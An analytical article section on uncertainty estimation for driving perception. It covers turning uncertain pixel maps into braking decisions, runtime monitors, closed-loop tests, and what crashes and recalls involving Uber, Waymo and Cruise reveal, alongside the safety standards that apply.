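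The benefit shrinks as the labels become more varied, and it disappears with three real datasets. γ-SSL's lead over other methods in uncertainty estimation similarly fell when the Oxford group switched to the more varied BDD labels.

Adding more footage made little difference. With GTA5 labels, extra Cityscapes frames lowered the score from 79.8 to 79.5, and adding footage from four other datasets brought it to 80.3.

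Footage protected against a poor choice of labelled data. When the team replaced one of the three synthetic datasets with another, the network trained without footage dropped from 79.7 to 75.9, while the one trained with footage dropped only from 81.5 to 80.8. Developers can't always know in advance which labelled data will match poorly, so this protection has some value even where the average gain is small.

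These results probably understate the value of footage on unusual roads, because Cityscapes is an easy target that resembles much of the labelled data. Englert and colleagues suggest keeping adaptation as a fallback for large shifts without labels, such as the Scottish Highlands. They also measured only accuracy. The Masked γ-SSL experiments measured uncertainty, but only with labels from Cityscapes, and BRAVO's main track allowed no target footage. None of the three tested whether footage still improves the warnings of a system with varied labels and a recent encoder, which is the question that matters most to a company that has both.

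A small number of target labels may again change how much the footage helps. When Englert and colleagues added 186 labelled Cityscapes images to the three real datasets, the network trained without footage reached 83.5 and the one trained with it reached 84.7, the same as a network trained with all 2,975 labels. At 1.5 hours per image, labelling those 186 images takes 279 hours, and a developer needs some labelled images from each new region anyway to test the warnings there.

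## From uncertain pixels to a driving decision

To turn a map of uncertain pixels into a decision to steer, brake or call for help, software has to work out which of those pixels belong together, whether they persist from frame to frame, and whether they lie where the vehicle is about to drive. It also has to decide how strongly to react.

The pixel scores used so far don't measure where errors fall or how they affect driving. In the invented table of 1,000 pixels, 50 were misclassified but marked certain. Those 50 might be scattered along the kerbs, so that the vehicle misjudges the edge of the road by a pixel here and there, or they might be clustered on a single child. Precision, recall and AUROC can be identical in both cases.

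### Grouping pixels into regions

The simplest way to group uncertain pixels is to join neighbouring ones into regions. Software can then treat each region as a possible object with a size and a position, and drop the smallest regions, which are often noise along object edges.

Dropping small regions can delay the detection of a real hazard. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 m tall and 0.4 m wide, standing 100 m ahead, covers about 12 by 4 pixels, or 48 in all. A filter that drops every region under 100 pixels hides the child from the rest of the system until the car is 69 m away. At 50 km/h, the car would reach the child in 7.2 seconds, and the filter delays detection by 2.2 of those seconds. A size limit in metres would avoid the problem, but it requires an estimate of distance.

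Some decisions, such as whether the car has left its ODD, require a single uncertainty score for the whole image. Most researchers get one by averaging the uncertainty of all the pixels. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with other ways of combining pixel uncertainties on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, most of them medical or microscope images. On six of the ten pairs, averaging was close to random guessing at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

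The average uncertainty over an image's pixels ignores where the uncertainty lies. An image with an uncertainty of 0.01 everywhere has the same average as one with an uncertainty of 1 on a hundredth of its pixels and 0 elsewhere, but only the second looks like a road with an object on it. Averaging only the pixels above a threshold can produce a lower value when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.4 give an average of 0.9. If the second pixel rises to 0.6, the average falls to 0.75.

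Guarino and colleagues measured what share of the total uncertainty lies in clusters, along edges or in patches where it varies a lot. They fitted a statistical model to these and other scores on familiar images, and flagged any image whose scores were improbable under the model. On average, this was among the best methods for finding unfamiliar images, though no method was best on every dataset. Much simpler methods that average the uncertainty within each predicted class were also among the best on average.

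The plain average did well on the one pair of street datasets. The network had trained on images from a video game, and the unfamiliar images were Cityscapes photographs, which raised the total uncertainty. This shift is large and affects the whole image, so the result is weak evidence that the average would work for one child on an otherwise familiar street.

### Tracking regions over time

Suppose a system gives one false stop signal per 10,000 frames. At 10 frames a second, that is one every 1,000 seconds, or about every 17 minutes. If a real hazard turns up once in 100 hours of driving, the car makes 360 needless stops for each necessary one.

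Tracking can remove many false signals. The software uses the car's movement to predict where a region should appear in the next frame, and reacts only if the region is there. If false signals were independent from frame to frame, requiring two in a row would cut them to one per 100 million frames, or one in about 116 days of continuous driving.

False signals in consecutive frames aren't independent, because a shadow that causes one will probably cause another in the next frame. If every false signal lasts ten frames, requiring a signal in two consecutive frames removes none of them. Requiring five consecutive frames also delays the decision by 0.4 seconds after the first detection, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m.

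### Checking the path and the other sensors

Most uncertain regions of an image don't affect how the car should drive over the next few seconds. Software can project each region onto the ground and check whether it overlaps the strip of road the car plans to cover. The car doesn't need to react if the model is uncertain about heather beside a Highland track or an odd patch of sky.

A horse beside the road is harder, because it may step out. Williams and colleagues point out that if the network labels the horse as something that can't move, the robot may drive on. They add that if the network labels it as some other moving thing, such as a car, the software may track it or predict its motion incorrectly. An uncertain label should therefore also make the motion prediction less specific and widen the margin around the planned path.

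Another option is to test the planner directly. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) probes the planner with hypothetical objects to decide where the car's object detector should look. The same method could be used to prioritize uncertain regions, with a region given lower priority if a hypothetical pedestrian there would not change the plan.

Other sensors can resolve some of the uncertainty. A laser scanner (LiDAR) can detect whether something rises above the road surface, which is enough to brake for the horse without identifying it. LiDAR helps less with a gravel track, where the shape is clear but it is unclear whether the surface counts as road.

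The confidence estimates from those sensors' networks can also be unreliable. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied networks that draw 3D boxes around objects using cameras or LiDAR. As in segmentation, one fixed correction does not carry over to unfamiliar conditions, so they adjusted the correction according to how typical an object's features are of the training data. This improved calibration for both sensors in familiar and shifted conditions. They warn that badly calibrated values might make tracking and planning brittle, but they tested only calibration, not driving.

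### Choosing a threshold

The same uncertainty map can be useful or nearly useless, depending on the rule used to act on it. The best demonstration is in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, where a network outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs and defers uncertain pixels to a clinician.

With uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, a fixed threshold deferred 33.4% of the pixels and lowered the error rate on the rest from 6.6% to 4.8%. Another rule ranked pixels by

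s = u × (1 − c)

where u is the uncertainty and c is 0 when the network gives "vessel" a probability of 50% and 1 when it is completely sure either way. This rule deferred only 10.9% of the pixels and lowered the error rate to 3.4%, using the same map.

The choice of rule mattered less when the uncertainty map was better. With test-time augmentation as the source of uncertainty, both rules reached an error rate of 2.9%, deferring 13.2% and 12.1% of the pixels. The lowest error rate, 1.3%, came from deferring the most uncertain 25% of pixels in every image. That rule might suit a clinician with a fixed amount of time for each image, but a car could not use it, because it flags a quarter of the pixels whether the road is empty or crowded.

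#### Conformal guarantees

A developer would prefer to choose an acceptable error rate and derive the threshold from it. Conformal methods allow this, with a mathematical guarantee. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applies one to street scenes its researchers filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. The three pixel classes are path, object and background.

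The method sets aside some labelled images for calibration. For each predicted class, it finds the largest threshold t for which

(wrong pixels with uncertainty ≤ t) / (all pixels with uncertainty ≤ t) ≤ α

where α is the target error rate. It does this for two measures of uncertainty, one aleatoric and one epistemic, and accepts a pixel only if it passes both thresholds.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new images are exchangeable, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics. If so, the error rate among accepted pixels should stay near α on average, however good the network is. Driving into a new region breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not hold under this kind of distribution shift. The paper reports that risk control weakened on a different dataset, and recommends constant monitoring and recalibration. Recalibration needs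 labelled images from the new place, although training on unlabelled footage was meant to reduce the need for labels.

Even within Lisbon, the results varied between networks. With a target of 1%, the network built on DINOv2 had an error rate of 0.5% on accepted path pixels. For SegFormer, another segmentation network, the paper reports an error rate of 98% at the same target and 35% at a target of 10%.

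SegFormer's figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports that 93% of its path labels were correct and that the 1% thresholds accepted 99% of path pixels. Those two numbers imply an error rate of 6% to 7%, which is still at least six times the target.

Such a guarantee also applies only to the average over pixels, so a model with a 1% error rate could still get every pixel of a distant child wrong.

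### Missed errors and needless stops

Let p be the probability that an uncertain region is a real obstacle. Stopping is the better choice if

p × (cost of hitting it) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.1%. For regions at that threshold, it will make about 1,000 needless stops for each necessary one.

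This calculation requires p to be a calibrated probability, and calibration tends to fail on unfamiliar streets. In the retinal study, recalibrating the probabilities did not improve deferral, because deferral there depends only on how the pixels rank by uncertainty. AUROC, the main score in the Oxford experiments, also measures only this ranking, so it does not test whether p is calibrated.

Williams and colleagues favour precision because they consider needless doubt "inefficient but less hazardous" than confident errors. This is reasonable for a slow robot on an empty track. On a motorway, a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, and stopping a car on a level crossing puts it in much greater danger. If a collision is only 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold in the calculation above rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

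Too many false stops can also lead to missed hazards. An operator whose cars stop every 17 minutes will probably raise the threshold to reduce the stops, which will also remove some real warnings. Underconfidence in traffic can therefore be hazardous as well as inefficient, though Williams and colleagues say only that it is less hazardous than overconfidence.

Slowing down is often a better response than stopping. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 m from 30 km/h. A slower car also captures more frames per metre, which gives it a better view of the uncertain region. A sensible policy might be to continue if the region is outside the car's path, slow down if it is in the path but has only just appeared, stop if it persists, and ask for help if the region is still uncertain after the car has stopped.

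A vehicle that cannot continue normally needs a separate plan for a fallback manoeuvre. The earlier system *AESOP* sends the vehicle to a fallback goal that an engineer chose in advance, without checking whether the way there is safe. A hard shoulder, for example, is a bad place to stop if a road crew is working on it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) instead uses a model that handles images and text to find possible goals in the scene, then plans a path to one of them that avoids places it judges dangerous.

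### Monitoring for errors or for strangeness

A runtime monitor watches a network in use and rejects outputs that look unsafe. Researchers often build monitors as out-of-distribution (OoD) detectors, assuming that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by asking how many errors a perfect OoD detector would catch.

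Researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known origin of each image. They tested 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images with each of two image classifiers, for 54 cases. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of the familiar ones.

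It also rejected many correct answers. One classifier was right on 93.7% of normal images and still on 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would reject about four correct answers for every error it caught.

These were small images of single objects, not street scenes, and the 7% depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are in the test. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 images, suppose 1% show unknown classes and the classifier is wrong on 5% of the others. It misclassifies all 100 unknown images and 495 known ones, so a perfect OoD detector would catch only 17% of the errors. On an ordinary drive, where unknown objects are rare, detecting them perfectly could still leave most errors undetected.

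Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed when they were tested on error detection instead of OoD detection. They conclude that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on aircraft that land by camera, takes the same view. This supports the Oxford group's choice of misclassification detection and is a reason not to give too much weight to the road-anomaly benchmarks.

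Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) go further in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. They argue that monitors should use information from the whole system to predict whether the robot will perform badly, rather than count the errors of a single network, which is only one part of that system. For a delivery drone, the measure might be how well it lands. For a car, it would matter a great deal if the network mislabelled a child, but not if it mislabelled a roof.

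They also note that it is often unclear how methods that do well on OoD datasets will affect a robot in use. The paper sets out research questions but reports no experiments, so evidence of that effect has to come from tests in which a system drives a vehicle.

### Experiments that measure driving

An open-loop test replays recorded driving and compares the system's choices with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the system's choices change what happens next, so a needless stop delays the car and a missed hazard can lead to a crash. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of highway roadworks scenes, includes both kinds of test. It notes that a replay can't show a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

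In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) ran one of the clearest closed-loop tests of uncertainty under shift. They trained several networks to imitate an expert driver in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator. Each network scores a planned path by how likely the expert is to drive it. The car must then choose a path even when the networks disagree.

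Suppose three networks give path A the log-likelihoods −1, −1 and −6, and path B −3 from each. Path A has the better average, −2.7 against −3. But its worst score is −6, so a cautious planner that judges each path by its worst score takes B. Filos and colleagues tried both rules, as well as an optimistic one that uses the best score, on kinds of road that the training town did not have:

| How the planner scores a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
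|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several networks, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Several networks, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Several networks, worst score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction. The optimistic planner is a control because it has the same networks as the other two planners but uses them differently. It did no better overall than a single network, so the gains come from taking disagreement into account, not just from having more networks.

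There were few runs (70, 40 and 50), and the difference on unusual turns is within the margin of error. The gains on hills and roundabouts are more convincing, but the best planner still failed on 58% of the roundabout runs.

The researchers also collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before each one. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning of a crash, but the likelihood from a single network was not. In another version, the car queries an expert when disagreement passes a threshold and learns from the answer. Its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. But the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which answers immediately, whereas a person would need part of those four seconds to understand the scene.

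#### Tests from 2026

*Check Your Blind Spots* measured collisions on 155 simulated routes that require braking for vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, each with three versions of the traffic. A route follower steered without seeing other road users, so only the braking depended on perception. A collision counted as preventable if it was not from the side or rear and a car with perfect information would have begun to brake in time. At speed v, that means at least v / (6 m/s²) + 0.4 s before contact, or 2.7 seconds at 50 km/h.

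In 465 runs per method, the planner-guided method had 2 preventable collisions and the four alternatives had 5 to 8 each. The ranking is encouraging, but the counts are small. If two methods were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 would still occur about 11% of the time. According to the paper, the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety".

In *GuardAD* (2026), adding a safety check to a driving system built from a multimodal language model raised the share of routes completed successfully from 8.46% to 12.32%. That is a relative gain of 46%, but the system still failed on nearly nine routes in ten, so the result is poor evidence that the check would help a more capable system.

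*AutoAgent0* (2026) monitors existing driving models and steps in without retraining them. Its monitor was tested on 160 simulated routes in 80 pairs, each with a familiar route and an unfamiliar counterpart. This design is useful because a monitor that always raised the alarm would do badly on the familiar routes.

None of these experiments uses a segmentation network's uncertainty map to control braking. The Oxford group's results are also pixel-level, so nobody yet knows how many collisions or needless stops a gain of 0.1 in AUROC would prevent. A closed-loop test could measure this by keeping the planner fixed and swapping the uncertainty maps, as *Check Your Blind Spots* kept the steering fixed and swapped the perception.

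### Driving systems with no segmentation step

Many recent driving systems use a single network, trained end to end, to turn sensor data into a planned path. Such a network may never label individual pixels, so one could object that pixel-level uncertainty is useful only for older system designs.

A driving system still needs an uncertainty estimate, but for its plan instead of for individual pixels. The planner of Filos and colleagues already does this by measuring how much the models in an ensemble disagree about paths rather than classes. The drawback is that any ensemble takes more computation than a single model.

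*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a separate monitor on the planner's outputs to predict which plans are likely to end in a collision. A high predicted risk triggers braking. The paper tests the monitor in closed loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator focused on dangerous situations. An older approach checks each plan against the predicted movements of other road users, but it needs accurate predictions, which an end-to-end planner may not supply.

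A monitor on the plan needs no rule for grouping pixels and no separate check of whether a region lies in the path, because the plan already reflects how the network weighs each part of the scene. But it gives less information about what is wrong than an uncertain region in an image, which shows an engineer or a remote operator where to look.

More training can also change how often such a system brakes without making it better at judging when to brake. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested end-to-end models on recordings from a van with three forward-facing cameras. For one model, further training raised the score for braking in response to a hazard from 0 to 0.640 or 0.439, depending on the training method. Its rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 1.000, the highest possible value, so the first score alone would exaggerate the improvement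 in safety.

A developer could still run a segmentation network with uncertainty estimates, such as γ-SSL, alongside an end-to-end driver. It would add some independent evidence, because the two networks learn different tasks. But as Guérin and colleagues point out, which inputs are handled correctly depends on the network. γ-SSL learns where its own labels are likely to be wrong, so the driving network may handle the heather well and fail on a stretch of road that γ-SSL labels correctly and with confidence.

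## Whether detecting unfamiliar scenes makes driving safer

The claim that a car becomes safer when it can flag unfamiliar scenes depends on six premises:

1. Serious crashes arise from perception errors on unfamiliar scenes.
2. The detector flags those errors.
3. It flags them early enough to matter.
4. The vehicle acts on the flag.
5. The action carries less risk than driving on.
6. False alarms do not cancel the gain.

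As an invented example, suppose that 30% of serious crashes arise from errors in unfamiliar scenes, the detector flags 80% of those errors, 70% of the flags come in time, the vehicle acts on 90% of those, and the action prevents the crash in 80% of cases. Multiplying these five rates gives the share of serious crashes that the detector prevents, about 12%, minus any that false alarms cause. Improving the detector from 80% to 90% raises the figure only to about 14%. Most research on uncertainty is about the detector, but crash investigations and recalls provide evidence about the other steps.

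### How crashes begin

There seems to be no public count of serious crashes that began with a perception error on an unfamiliar scene. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reviewed 736 crashes on public roads with automated driving switched on. According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of these crashes to the police. The automated vehicles were unlikely to have struck the other vehicle or contributed most to the crash, and a better detector can do little to help a car that somebody else hits.

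Some known failures also involve familiar things. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then moved off before the lights went out. The cars had already responded to the bus, so a warning that the scene was unfamiliar would probably not have helped. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the update. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the fix had failed.

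The first premise is therefore true of some crashes, but nobody knows how many. The share probably also depends on the vehicle, since a robotaxi that keeps to streets its operator has mapped should meet fewer unfamiliar scenes than a car on a Highland track.

### Tempe, 2018

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of unstable perception. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, published a detailed timeline of the crash in 2019.

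The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Over the next four seconds or so, the software switched its label for her several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each change of label also made the software ignore her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it failed to recognize that she was steadily crossing the road.

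The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel almost at the moment of the collision.

A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 32 m to stop from 44 mph, a distance it would cover in 1.6 seconds without braking. A decision to brake within three and a half seconds of the first detection would therefore have left room to stop. Braking at the same rate starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 22 mph.

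So the sensors detected something early enough, but the software didn't turn the detection into a timely response. The changing labels resemble the inconsistency that γ-SSL learns from, but the investigation doesn't show that an uncertainty estimate would have saved Herzberg's life. To know whether the changing labels were a useful warning, we would need to know how often labels also changed for harmless objects. If they changed constantly, a car that braked for each change would have been undriveable, and Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms.

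The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber had already chosen to suppress emergency braking for a second, and a warning from the perception system would have had to work under that policy.

### Detecting a flood and driving into it

In a more recent case, a car detected a hazard but kept going. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

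The detector worked in this case, and early enough for the car to slow down. Slowing down was a sensible first response, but a car also needs a rule for when to stop. Waymo's software did not reliably stop the car on faster roads, and a more accurate detector would not have fixed that.

Waymo's interim remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This requires only a forecast and a list of risky roads, so the car doesn't have to recognise a flood. It works for hazards that people can predict, but would not help with a horse that wanders onto the road.

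### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is harder to assign to one premise. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, joined by "and/or": the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or it did not recognise the construction zone. A better detector might have helped if a car failed to recognise the zone, but if the car recognised it and gave more weight to avoiding something else, the fault was in the decision. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the 13 entries had each cause, though Waymo did write that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise the closure signs.

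The remedy dealt with several of the premises. Waymo improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one incident, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

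On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesman calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and as of 30 November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

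The failure of the June update is a reason to be cautious about safety claims. An engineer could reasonably have expected better recognition, lower speeds and more remote help to solve the problem. The update may have made the cars enter closures less often, but it is impossible to tell without knowing how many closures they passed before and after it. Either way, the regulator considered eleven entries in six weeks too many.

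Construction zones are also hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar. Cones and closure signs are common on American freeways, and a company with Waymo's mileage must have many pictures of them, but a particular arrangement of cones can still be new to the network. An out-of-distribution detector trained to find strange objects might not flag a row of cones, even if the driving system misidentifies the lane they close.

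Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. An uncertainty map of a single image could not have marked the officer while the officer was hidden. The car had to remember from earlier images that somebody was directing traffic.

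### What companies disclose about uncertainty

Waymo does not state in its recall reports on floods and construction zones whether its software labels pixels or how it estimates uncertainty. Phrases such as "potentially untraversable" and "may be in a construction zone" suggest that the cars act on graded estimates as well as yes-or-no detections. Those estimates could come from cameras, laser scanners, maps, a separate monitor or a combination of these.

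The NTSB's account of the Uber crash is far more detailed, but it describes labels for whole tracked objects, not for pixels. So none of these incidents is evidence for or against pixel-level uncertainty, though they do test the steps that must follow any warning for it to prevent a crash.

Outside researchers could learn much more if companies published, for each incident, whether and when the system flagged uncertainty and how the planner responded. They could then tell whether the system failed to detect a problem or failed to act on it, as Waymo's report on the flood already allows for one event.

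### When the response causes the harm

The assumption that the action is safer than continuing proved badly wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

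Cruise's law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent published their findings in January 2024. The car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so it pulled over to get out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. It also failed to track the pedestrian's position.

Pulling over is normally a good fallback manoeuvre, since a car that stops in a live lane can cause another crash. But choosing a fallback and carrying it out safely both depend on perception, and a vehicle is most likely to need a fallback when its perception has just failed. The choice may therefore rest on the same error. An uncertainty estimate could help if it were also used in making this choice. For instance, if it showed that the system could not identify what the car had hit, the car should stay still until a person has checked.

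California suspended Cruise's permits that month. According to a California Assembly document, the company lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so the crash was not the only reason for the suspension.

Unexpected braking is a more common failure of safety responses. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of sudden braking with driver assistance switched on, often at highway speeds. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries from the braking at the time. In December 2022 it opened another investigation into Cruise cars that had braked hard and then been hit from behind, and closed it in 2024 after Cruise issued a software recall.

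These cases support the concern that false alarms carry a physical risk, but they don't measure that risk. A count of complaints doesn't show how often a car brakes needlessly per mile, or how often the driver was wrong to think there was no reason to brake. Determining whether the harm from false alarms cancels the benefit of correct ones would require the rates of both for the same system on the same roads, and the severity of the outcomes of each.

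### What the crash statistics can settle

Waymo's overall safety record is good by the company's own figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The second figure is based on few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes for its cars and 58 for human drivers. From chance alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

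IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports broadly similar results from a smaller sample and a different method. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% lower. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

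Both sets of figures have limits:

- **Freeways:** Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo has likewise described its human benchmarks as being for surface streets. Neither comparison is much help in judging the freeway operations that California stopped.
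- **Empty cars:** Driverless cars often have nobody inside, so fewer people are there to be hurt. This lowers the injury rate without making crashes any rarer.
- **Changing software:** Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. Miles from several years ago may say little about the current system.
- **Mapped roads:** Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, which limits how many unfamiliar scenes they meet.

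A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious weakness on a particular kind of scene. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn freeway closures, so those incidents add nothing to its crash statistics. They were still dangerous, because road workers may be on foot in a closed lane that a car enters at speed. Regulators and companies need to count separately how often cars enter closed lanes, and ideally divide that count by the number of closures the cars pass.

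The figures also don't show what caused the improvement. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A robotaxi avoids those problems whether or not it can detect an unfamiliar scene. Remote staff also help cars that get into difficulty, so the safety record partly reflects their work. Testing whether uncertainty estimates contributed would require comparing the same fleet with the estimates switched on and off, which no company is likely to try on public roads.

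### What standards and rules require

Safety standards and regulations take unfamiliar conditions seriously, but mostly by asking a developer to argue that it has dealt with them. The main ones are:

| Standard or rule | Date | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | A search for hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | A safety argument for AI components, covering training data, testing and monitoring in use |
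| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A structured safety case for the whole vehicle, updated with evidence from its use |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Automated lane-keeping systems that recognise the limits of their ODD and hand over or stop |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 2022 | Fully automated vehicles that detect the limits of their ODD and bring themselves to a safe state |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | 2024 | Self-driving vehicles as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
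| California DMV rules | Revised April 2026 | Staged testing and permits tied to a declared ODD |

None of them sets a minimum rate at which a vehicle must detect unfamiliar scenes.

ISO 21448 is the closest standard to the subject because it covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as a working camera and network mistaking a horse for a car. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the system or restrict its use until the risk from them is acceptable. They choose the acceptance criteria and have to justify them. A detector such as γ-SSL could be part of that justification, but the standard does not require a detector.

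ISO/PAS 8800 extends this kind of reasoning to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Under UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, developers are expected to track indicators that would show a safety claim to be wrong. A rising number of entries into closed lanes would be one such indicator. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance.

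#### Leaving the operational design domain

Rules about leaving the ODD work best where the boundary is easy to measure. Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission includes a map of its northern California ODD, with an expansion that the DMV approved in November 2025. A car can accurately check its position against a map, but it has much more difficulty judging whether the water ahead is too deep or a row of cones closes the lane. These conditions can arise well inside the mapped area.

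A driver may not have time to take over when the scene changes suddenly. Under UN Regulation 157, a lane-keeping system that reaches the limit of its ODD alerts the driver to take over and normally allows at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation's original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, required the system to detect objects at least 46 m ahead, a distance a car covers in 2.8 seconds at 60 km/h. Handing over to the driver therefore suits a motorway exit or approaching rain, but not a strange object on the road, for which the regulation separately requires an emergency manoeuvre. A robotaxi cannot hand over in any of these cases because it has no driver.

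The 46 m requirement sets a distance for perception, but not how often the system must recognise that it doesn't understand something. The British law also requires a vehicle that can ask a person to take control to give them enough time to do so, and to cope safely if nobody responds. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative target for overall safety of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95% confidence from driving alone. At an average of 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance in Waymo's data. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on simulation, closed-track tests and argument, which all depend on somebody having thought of the relevant scenarios.

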